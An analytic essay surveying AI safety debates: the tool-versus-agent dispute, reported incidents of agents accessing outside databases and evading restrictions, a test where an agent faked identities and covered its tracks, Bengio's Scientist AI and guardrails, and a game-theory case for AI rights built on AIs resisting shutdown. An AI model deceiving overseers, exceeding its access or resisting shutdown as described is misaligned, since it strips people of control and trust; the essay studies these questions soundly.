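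Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, which perceive and act on a changing world, revise their understanding of it and devise new goals. They argue that more data and computing power will not turn the models into agents. People mistake them for agents partly because stories have always used invented characters to pass on information. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They point out that people have also often treated markets and bureaucracies as if they had intentions.

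This account fits a language model by itself better than it fits a coding agent, because the agent's harness lets it act on a changing environment and revise its plans, even if its only goals are those its operator gave it. Farrell and colleagues accept that future AI systems might be more like intelligent agents, but they consider the effects of present models a separate and more pressing subject.

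Their comparison with markets also does not imply that people are in control. They mention that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and gave little attention to the housing market, where instability built up until the 2008 crisis. None of the institutions involved needed a mind or a hostile purpose for the result to be disastrous.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

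In September 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had accessed outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, after failing to complete the tasks it had set them. Journalists and others described such agents as "rogue". In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects that the word implies an independent decision to do something prohibited, while OpenAI does not appear to have prohibited hacking. The agents had to collect data, and they used whatever means were available. He thinks calling them rogue shifts the blame from the company to its software.

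Higgins claims that AI cannot think for itself or act independently, and that OpenAI is responsible for what happened.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, give a philosophical argument for the view that AI remains a tool. They call language models "plot extenders" because they continue a line of action already under way. They argue that language models, unlike people, cannot step back from a plan that keeps failing, ask whether it still makes sense, and then take responsibility for it. They also think it is contradictory to fear that an extremely intelligent system will destroy the world by following an order too literally, since a truly general intelligence would recognise that the order had become absurd.

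A system might recognise that people don't want what it is doing and carry on anyway, because knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. If language models really cannot question a bad plan, that is also a reason to worry about giving them power. Archer and Suhendra agree that AI poses risks, but they think the danger comes from the limits of its intelligence rather than from rebellion.

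Higgins's evidence that OpenAI set no limits is also thin. He relies partly on a post in which the company's head, Sam Altman, mentions the agents' "use of internet access", but that phrase does not show what the agents were told not to do. Agents did have limits in some other incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan report that OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions on doing so. OpenAI is still at fault for weak restrictions, but that is a different failure from setting none.

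The claim about responsibility can be true even if the agents act independently. Employers are often liable for harm their employees do at work, although employees have minds and aims of their own. A company that builds agents and gives them access to the internet could be liable in the same way, and the agents' unpredictability would be a reason for it to take more care. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to clarify that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, also takes the danger from AI seriously and calls for aggressive regulation.

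The word "tool" can shift blame as well. *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain* criticises companies that describe their systems as neutral instruments and hold the user responsible for any harm, as if they were selling kitchen knives. There is little sign that talk of rogue agents has protected the companies so far. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction as fierce, and say that most of the tech community outside AI has blamed ineptitude and negligence. On his blog, in *Entries Tagged "AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier prefers the term "genie behavior". Genies in stories grant wishes in ways the wisher did not intend, so the term leaves room to blame the wisher and does not suggest a rebellion.

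### Field's survey of AI experts

People who work on AI are divided over whether it will remain a tool. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 of them, and 111, or about 10%, responded. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

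Participants in Field's survey rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. Field calls the first "AI as a controllable tool". People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls the second "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field's abstract reports that 78% of all respondents agreed that these researchers should be concerned, though the results table gives 77%.

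These clusters are correlations between beliefs and do not divide the respondents into two camps. The average answer on whether AIs will be tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. Since 43% thought that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth thought both. Holding both views is reasonable, because people can exaggerate a serious risk. The statement about tools also combines two ideas, so someone who expected AI agents to act on their own but pursue only their operators' goals would have found it hard to answer.

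Respondents who knew more about AI safety were somewhat less likely to hold the tool view. Among those more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence", 29% expected AIs to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But the links were weak. Familiarity with the term had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

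Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, but people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts. Three were warnings about AI or technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Field found no clear difference between the groups in how opinions changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that hearing the arguments would be enough to persuade sceptics.

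The survey is too small and selective to show how common either view is among experts. Only 87 participants reached its final third. Field's percentages for their occupations match a group of 86, which would include 14 people from industry and 8 safety researchers. People interested in AI risk may also have been more likely to reply. But the survey shows that technically trained people disagree about whether AI will have goals of its own, so expertise in building AI is not enough to settle the question.

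### Steps that nobody foresaw

The best reply to the tool view is that people can build an AI system, own it and choose its task, and it can still take steps that none of them foresaw. This can happen even if the system has no mind. The UK's AI Security Institute found this when it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Techdirt, 2026), Glyn Moody recounts how one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to seek a maintainer's approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

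According to Schneier's blog, the institute ran the challenge 122 times, and agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 runs. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, so he accepts part of Higgins's complaint. But these agents were not tools in the way a hammer is, because a person has to decide on each use of a hammer. The agent worked out the deception within the task and conditions that the institute had chosen.

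Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the objection that AI agents may act in ways their developers did not foresee. A chess program also makes moves that its programmers did not foresee, but it is harmless because it can only move chess pieces. Likewise, people who restrict an agent's access do not need to predict its plans. This answer depends on the restrictions being strong enough, though, and an agent with open internet access can reach a vast number of websites and people.

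### What would count against the tool view

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people using AI can keep up with AI, and they make predictions that could test this. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI were clearly better at either task, that would weaken their claim. A good test of persuasion would need serious stakes, and they criticise earlier tests in which subjects had nothing to lose or only a small sum, such as a £20 bonus.

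Rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work would also be evidence against their view, especially if organisations skipped trials in less important work. In 2025 they knew of no such case, and they said the speed of adoption should continue to be tracked.

The claim that AI has no goals of its own needs different evidence. Evidence against it would be an agent that pursued the same aim across unrelated tasks, even when doing so violated its instructions and did not help complete the tasks. The false identities in the institute's test are not evidence of such an aim, because they seem to have been a means of completing the challenge.

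An incident at a careless company shows little about whether careful companies could have prevented it. If agents repeatedly escaped restrictions that independent experts had tested and judged adequate, that would be much stronger evidence that careful companies cannot control them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect problems to become visible early. A disaster without smaller incidents before it would contradict that expectation, and so would the discovery that capable agents had been hiding harmful actions for years. The agents in the known incidents were clumsy, but this is only limited reassurance, because agents that hide their actions well are less likely to be discovered.

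## The case for powerful AI that is not an agent

Kapoor and Narayanan would let companies build agents and then limit what those agents can access. Other researchers would prefer that nobody build very capable agents, at least until someone knows how to make them safe. They share Grace's and Carlsmith's worry about intelligent systems with goals of their own, but they think powerful AI doesn't have to be an agent. They argue that most of what people want from AI is knowledge and reasoning, and that developers can provide both without giving the system goals.

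### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this argument in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The institute's researchers expected advanced AI to be an agent that maximises some quantity, and they were trying to find a quantity that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky objected that ordinary software works differently. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. The program is not built to get anyone to take the route, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

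Karnofsky thought that tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then reports that action, with its likely results and the main alternatives, instead of taking it. He argued that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, since nearly all existing software can run this way. He also thought that a sufficiently capable tool could help people work out how to make agents safe before building any.

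He conceded that some programs can run in either mode, as IBM's Watson did when it played the quiz show Jeopardy! He also considered the argument that some developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals, but replied that this danger would differ from the one the institute described. Those developers would be ignoring an obvious precaution, whereas the institute feared that even careful programmers would fail.

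A tool's job is usually harder than the Google Maps example suggests. A driver can judge a route because only a few things about it matter, such as the time and the tolls. A plan to rebuild a country's electricity grid would have thousands of effects, and the program would have to choose a few to display. The user could reject the plan only for faults that appeared in the summary or that the user already knew to look for.

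### Drexler's services

Karnofsky's tool was still a single, very capable system. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that no such system was necessary. He expected broad superhuman ability to come from a growing collection of services, each using bounded resources to do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could expand to cover any task people wanted done, which is why he called the idea Comprehensive AI Services. Together, the services could match a general agent's abilities without any of them needing a long-term aim for the world.

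Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. AI research can be divided into tasks, such as proposing designs, producing training data and running tests, and separate systems could do these for human developers. Progress could then become very fast without an agent that rewrites itself, which was the older picture of how AI would improve AI.

He expected some services to be agents themselves, with narrow jobs. He also accepted that people could use advanced services to build a general agent with open-ended goals, and that criminals or governments could misuse the services directly. He hoped that by then the rest of the world would have equally capable services to defend itself.

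AI companies now train one general model and use it for translation, circuit design and much else, instead of training a separate system for each task. The instructions and permissions around the model therefore set most of the limits on each service, and the model itself could do far more than any one job requires.

### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio. In *Introducing LawZero*, he asks whether it is still wise to model AI on humans, with their biases and potential for deception, as machines approach or pass human competence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system modelled on an idealised scientist, who tries to understand the world and has no stake in how it turns out.

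Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act (which they call affordances) and goal-directedness. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but almost unable to act. They claim that an AI system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could take no action except reporting probabilities. Removing one of the three should be enough, but they restrict both goals and affordances because each is a matter of degree and either restriction might fail.

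Under one definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires one if developers give cats twice the weight of dogs. A language model trained only to predict text has no goal in this sense. Developers usually give it one by training it further on human ratings, and a user can give it a temporary one in a prompt.

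Scientist AI would have two parts. The first, the world model, would generate theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. It would weight each theory by how well it predicts the data and how simple it is. If each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, a theory 10 bits shorter than an equally accurate one gets 1,024 times as much weight.

The second part, the inference machine, uses the weighted theories to answer questions:

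P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Here X is the question, Y a possible answer and D the data, and the sum runs over all theories T. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives a new drug a 60% chance of damaging the liver and the other gives it none. The answer should be 30%. Ordinary training methods often let a system settle on one theory, so it might confidently report that the drug won't damage the liver.

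No computer can list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum, partly by practising on examples the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, which can learn from games generated with those rules. They hope good theories of the world are similarly compact. In 2025 they acknowledged that researchers had tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a fairly small network to write out.

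### A check on agents

Besides helping scientists, the system could act as a guardrail for agents that other companies build. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes a specified harm, and block the action if the estimate passed a threshold. Averaging over theories helps because safety rules are often ambiguous. If an action breaks a rule on one plausible reading and complies on another, the estimate reflects both, and the guardrail can block the action without deciding which reading is right.

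Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent might find harmful actions that look safe. This requirement is hard to meet because a developer of non-agentic AI would have to keep up with the companies that build the strongest agents, or those companies would have to share their models.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact rule for the system's own answers. The guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. They note that this rule assumes withholding is the cautious choice. A hospital that relied on the system for urgent advice would need a different rule.

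### Keeping agency from emerging by accident

A system designed without goals may still develop them in training. The main safeguard is to train it on a fixed set of data and never on what happens after people receive its answers. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues called this requirement consequence invariance. It rules out, for instance, training several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts led to the decisions users were happiest with. The system could still learn to predict the consequences of its answers, but training would never reward it for bringing them about.

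Scientist AI's training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect. More computing power should bring a real system closer to that solution, so Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, the reverse of what they expect from agents. The system also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan over many answers. Its preference for simple theories should count against any theory that includes a hidden agenda.

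### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. In July 2026 it had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the system's core components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that the Canadian and German governments had committed up to C$300 million.

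The experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page used other developers' language models, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out some signals or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish blanking from noise. Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to recognise that it is being trained. It might then behave well only in training, which is a reason to want a system that has nothing to gain from behaving differently in training and in use.

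That experiment concerns the problem and does not test LawZero's solution. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article from November 2026, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In late 2026, the case for Scientist AI therefore rested on theory, and nobody knew whether such a system could be as capable as the best agents.

### Mitchell's five levels of autonomy

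Someone could accept that agents are dangerous without rejecting all of them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object only to the highest level on a five-level scale of autonomy. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked the following year.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
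| Router | Which branch of the program runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to run a function, including its inputs | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. At the third level, a model that misunderstands a request may pick the wrong function, while at the fourth, each mistake can lead to others. A hypothetical agent that gets 99% of its steps right, with independent errors, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Agents that check their work can repair some errors but cannot undo others, such as sending a confidential file. At the top level, a system free to write and run any code might override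 the controls people had placed on it.

The argument does not require AI to have goals of its own. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI systems have agency in the philosophical sense, because these systems are not known to have beliefs or desires. One of their main examples is hijacking, in which a malicious outsider tricks an agent that has access to its user's confidential information into sending it out.

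Mitchell and colleagues drew their evidence from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted it by the human values at stake. This is a good way to find the kinds of harm that autonomy could make worse, but it does not measure how often those harms occur at each level of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues accept that some benefits also grow with autonomy, but they think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

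It is unclear how many current systems their proposal would rule out. A coding agent writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top of the table. But they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can do so "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent confined to one folder would not qualify unless it could get out. Under that definition, the proposal depends heavily on whether the constraints hold and comes close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control.

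### When someone carries out the plans

One objection to any non-agentic planner is that a short program can turn it into an agent by carrying out its answers in a loop, as a harness does with a language model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do this to Scientist AI, deliberately or by accident. They propose using another copy of the system to screen the questions and answers, and call for security measures and laws. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

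The objection refutes the idea that non-agentic AI would keep the world free of agents. Screening works only while the system's operators leave it on, and someone who stole a copy of the system could remove it. The writer Gwern Branwen has also argued that agents will outcompete tools, which would give even honest companies a reason to turn their tools into agents.

Even so, an agent built this way could be easier to inspect than one whose goals emerged in training. Its builder would write its aim into the surrounding program, where other people could read and change it, and the model inside would have no reason to resist the change. The agent could still do terrible harm if its builder chose a harmful aim. The design therefore protects mainly against AI with goals of its own, and much less against people who misuse AI.

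### When an answer changes the outcome

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on what they read. A forecast that a candidate will lose may keep her supporters at home, and a forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on it. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to influence events so that its forecasts come true.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive, but the forecast may be wrong about the real world, where people do read it. In the 2026 paper, the system instead predicts what would happen if it released a particular forecast, and then looks for a forecast that would still be correct after its release.

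When a forecast influences the outcome it predicts, sometimes several different forecasts would each be accurate. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a number rises or falls by one at each step, and the chance of a rise matches the published forecast as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A system could drive the number towards 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number was below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it was above. Its forecasts would be perfectly accurate, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that it was steering the number.

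A predictor that treated mirror-image outcomes alike could not do this, because any pull towards 10 would have to come with an equal pull towards −10. It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, and accept that a partly trained predictor may lack it. They also leave open how much protection it would give in realistic cases. Where several forecasts would all be correct, someone still has to choose among possible futures. They want the surrounding program to do this by written rules that people can audit, such as picking the forecast with the lowest risk of harm.

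### Aims learned from human text

Most training data comes from people, who often write about what they want. A model that learns to continue the sentence "I would do anything to stay alive" may also learn the behaviour that goes with it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the data before training, a step they call contextualization. The sentence would become a record that a certain author wrote those words on a certain date, and the system's task would be to explain why.

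In the data, only direct measurements, proofs, the results of computations and hypotheses that the system must assess are written as plain statements of fact. If the data record that an author called a medicine safe, the system must also estimate whether the medicine is safe. A user can then ask about the medicine itself, and the answer should not just repeat what most people say about it.

The 2026 paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished method. The approach also assumes that a system can learn to judge facts in fields such as politics, where nearly all the data are claims rather than measurements. Bengio and colleagues say this assumption needs testing.

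Another weakness of LawZero's near-term plan is that the first guardrails could share some of the tendencies they have to detect in agents. The 2025 paper proposes to make them by adapting an existing model, and to train a Scientist AI from scratch later. The existing model would already have learned from ordinary human text, and probably from human ratings too. The success or failure of these guardrails would also be weak evidence about the full design.

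### Hidden agency in a question-answering system

Carlsmith acknowledged that a system that only answers questions might still choose its answers for their effect on people. Rewarding true answers may not prevent this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as one that reports the system's own best guess, and warns that training for truth may produce a system that is dishonest in situations unlike its training. A developer who could not read the system's beliefs would have no direct way to tell whether its answers were honest.

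Bengio and colleagues reply in part by proposing that the system state its reasons. A component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, the system estimates the probability of each, and the final answer depends on those estimates. A false rationale should then produce inconsistencies that training penalises. They admit that some beliefs might never appear in words, so this solves only part of the problem.

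Their other reply is that dangerous predictors are rare. They consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, as when a guardrail underestimates the danger at each stage of a plot while remaining accurate about nearly everything else. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones at any given level of error, and let C be the most by which training could multiply that share. Then

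P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because so few patterns of error would serve a harmful plan. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing anything.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the safety case depends on how large they are, and the paper measures neither. The estimate of C is the more doubtful. Training finds predictors that a random search would almost never find, and pursuing goals might help a system predict well, for instance by planning which calculations to do next. If so, training could make goal-directed predictors much more common without rewarding harm. Consequence invariance removes the most obvious cause of hidden goals, an advantage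 over training on human approval, but it does not rule out goals that arise because they improve prediction.

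## The case for building agents and governing them

If nobody can guarantee that a capable AI system has no goals, people could accept new agents and try to live with them. Societies already live with companies, which are powerful artificial actors. A company can outlive its founders, own property that belongs to none of its staff, and pursue goals of its own. Chai and Railton point out that courts and regulators can still fine it, withdraw its licence or break it up, even though it has no single mind and no moral feelings. They think the law could treat AI agents much the same way.

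Supporters of this approach have proposed training agents to have good character, making them obey the law, and giving them property they could lose. A society could do all of these, but each depends on a different assumption about why an agent would behave well.

### Training a character

Developers can write down the character and priorities they want an agent to have, and then train the model towards them. Anthropic has published such a document, which it calls a constitution, for its model Claude, and OpenAI has published its Model Spec. The philosopher Seth Lazar describes an early form of Anthropic's method, in which another model compares two responses from the model being trained, and training rewards the one that better fits a written principle.

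In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) was impressed by the moral sensitivity of models trained on human or AI feedback. He asked ChatGPT to imagine that it was a robot assistant watching a woman leave a supermarket with several bags while reaching for a small child's hand. Its answer favoured carrying the groceries over holding the child's hand, because the latter might make the child or the mother uncomfortable, and noted that the woman might not want help. This is a single anecdote, and noticing what matters is only part of behaving well. Lazar says people also need a way to organise their moral concepts, the motivation to act on them, and enough self-control to do so.

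Chai and Railton argue that training an agent simply to obey is not the safer choice, because the person giving the orders may be malicious. They compare AI agents to children, who from the age of three or four begin to resist requests that they see as harmful or unfair. Parents want this, since they can't always be present and other adults may be abusive. But evolution gave children social instincts that an AI agent lacks, so an agent's independent judgement could be much worse than a child's. Chai and Railton call the creation of many such agents "a problem of unknown dimensions".

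Lazar had several doubts about written principles. Claude learned them one at a time, so it was unclear how it would choose when two of them conflicted. Lazar was writing about an unstructured list, and Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026, but even a clear ranking leaves the model to decide hard cases. Researchers had also found it easy to remove a model's good behaviour with further training. Finally, a judge who approves an agent's plan has not seen all its effects, unlike a judge of text, who has seen everything the model produced.

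### Goals in plain language

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents built on language models reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Much of the older worry about AI concerned systems that maximise some quantity, where a small mistake in defining it could be disastrous. An operator can give a language-based agent its goal in ordinary words, which other people can read and correct. Lazar, who draws on their paper, adds that the operator can tell such an agent to pursue the goal only at a reasonable cost and to ask if it is unsure. People often give human assistants such instructions, but earlier software could not have understood them.

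This is a good answer to the fear that an agent will take its orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear that training has given it an aim of its own, because that aim would not appear in the written instructions. Plain-language instructions are also easy to lose or replace. Summer Yue's instruction to wait may have been lost. Lazar points out that outsiders can hijack language models because the models do not clearly distinguish commands from other text.

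### Agents that obey the law

People disagree about what good character is, and a company that writes a character for its agents decides the question for everyone who deals with them. The law, at least, is made through a public process. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to obey it. They call AI agents "a new type of actor" and expect them to become increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if a person took them.

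An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a set of human rules, uses legal methods to interpret them, and assumes that they apply to it as they would to a person. It does so whether or not the person it works for wants it to. If a firm told its accounting agent to hide income from the tax authorities, an agent aligned only with its operator would do it, while a law-following agent would refuse.

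Refusal matters most when the operator is a government. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that officials should not entrust agents with government power before verifying that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it. Perfectly obedient agents would replace officials who might have refused an illegal order.

Legal duties usually belong to legal persons, who also have rights. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "legal actorship" instead, under which an agent would have duties without the full rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical review of the idea, finds an analogue in Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality.

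Even a perfectly law-following agent could do harm. Legislators wrote most laws for people, so the laws may not cover acts that only software can perform. Some governments also have cruel laws. Training an agent to respect the law is difficult in the same ways as training it to be honest or kind. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step", and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the technology as "plausibly desirable".

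### Who answers for an agent

For now, courts can act only against the people and companies behind an agent. California's November 2026 lawsuit, for example, named OpenAI as the defendant, not its software. The great advantage of holding operators and developers liable is that a court does not need to know what goal the agent was pursuing.

Assigning liability becomes harder when nobody seems to be at fault. Chai and Railton imagine a driverless car that has passed every safety test but causes an accident while its human co-pilot is taking proper care. Lawmakers could make the manufacturer pay anyway, as they do for some other dangerous products and activities. The legal scholar Noam Kolt has looked for guidance in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) cite his list of existing law's shortcomings, and they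 expect rules designed to hold people accountable to fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight.

A court also needs to know whose agent caused the damage. Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed that agents carry identifiers, much as cars have number plates, and that someone keep records of what the agents do. Chai and Railton explain that agents are harder to identify than cars because the program that drives a car runs partly on distant computers and several agents may work on one task. Companies also continually update or replace agents, so an agent may be running on a different model within days of causing damage.

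Identifiers would help most with agents whose operators want to follow the rules. Criminals would have no reason to label their agents honestly, so banks and websites would need to turn away agents without a valid identifier.

### Why each side would attack first

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A fine deters a company because it has money to lose, but an AI agent owns nothing and its owner can delete it at any time. Salib and Goldstein think this gives a misaligned agent a reason to fight. Goldstein had earlier defended language agents, but here he and Salib consider what to do if alignment partly fails. They assume that AI systems have goals that conflict with human ones, can anticipate what people will do, and are powerful enough that neither side could be sure of winning a fight.

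Under current law, such a system is property. If it shared 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would replace it with one that shared 80%. The replaced system could no longer pursue its goals, so it would have reason to resist, and the state would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humanity and the AIs. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

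| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AIs expect people to leave them alone, they get 3,000 by doing the same and 5,000 by attacking. If they expect people to attack, they get nothing by staying peaceful and 1,000 by fighting. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humanity. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000.

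The conclusion depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. For it to hold, a surprise attack must have a higher payoff than peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that a different game might describe the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

A peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Threatening to punish the AIs would not help either, since they already expect people to shut them down.

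A right not to be deleted might work, but only with some payoffs. In one version of the game, people still make the AIs work for them but treat them less harshly. The AIs get 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get for fighting, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves, so one side would always have a reason to break the arrangement. The AIs would also know that people might take the right away later.

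### How trade changes the payoffs

Courts can enforce small bargains between people and AIs, even though they could not enforce a peace treaty. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. In a simple example without courts, an honest exchange gives each side 3 points, but a side that takes the goods and gives nothing back gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If each side expects the other to cheat, they do not trade and get 1 point each. When the victim can sue, cheating brings only 2 points, so honest trade is best for both. The AI also needs property rights so that it can keep what it earns, and the right to sue for damage so that people cannot bargain by threatening to destroy it.

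Three points is far less than 5,000, but the two sides can keep trading for as long as both survive. After 1,667 honest trades, each side has 5,001 points. The possibility of repeated trade therefore changes Salib and Goldstein's game.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | Over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Peace is now the best choice for each side if it expects the other to choose peace. War can still happen, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If V is the total value of future trade to one side, and q is the probability it gives to the other side trading peacefully, it should trade when

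q × V > q × 5,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000

Each side must be at least 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace if V is 5,001, but only about 17% sure if V is 10,000. Peace therefore requires either a lot of trust or a lot of future trade. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough that people could force them to work. Choosing to trade with them instead would be a credible sign of peaceful intentions.

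The model doesn't account for the possibility that a later gain may be worth less than an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including this discount would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000 points, and a steeper discount lowers the total. The discount per trade could easily be small enough if the two sides traded thousands of times a year, but not if the AI expected people to withdraw its rights within weeks.

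There is some evidence that trade makes war between people less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914, and Salib and Goldstein say that fear of a rising rival may have caused the First World War. AI systems that were rapidly becoming more capable would also be rising rivals.

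### What people could still sell

Trade keeps the peace only while both sides expect to gain from it, and AIs may eventually do every job better than people. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could still have a comparative advantage. Suppose a tax lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost income. An accountant needs an hour but charges only $300, so she hires the accountant. An AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might similarly pay people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the maintenance better.

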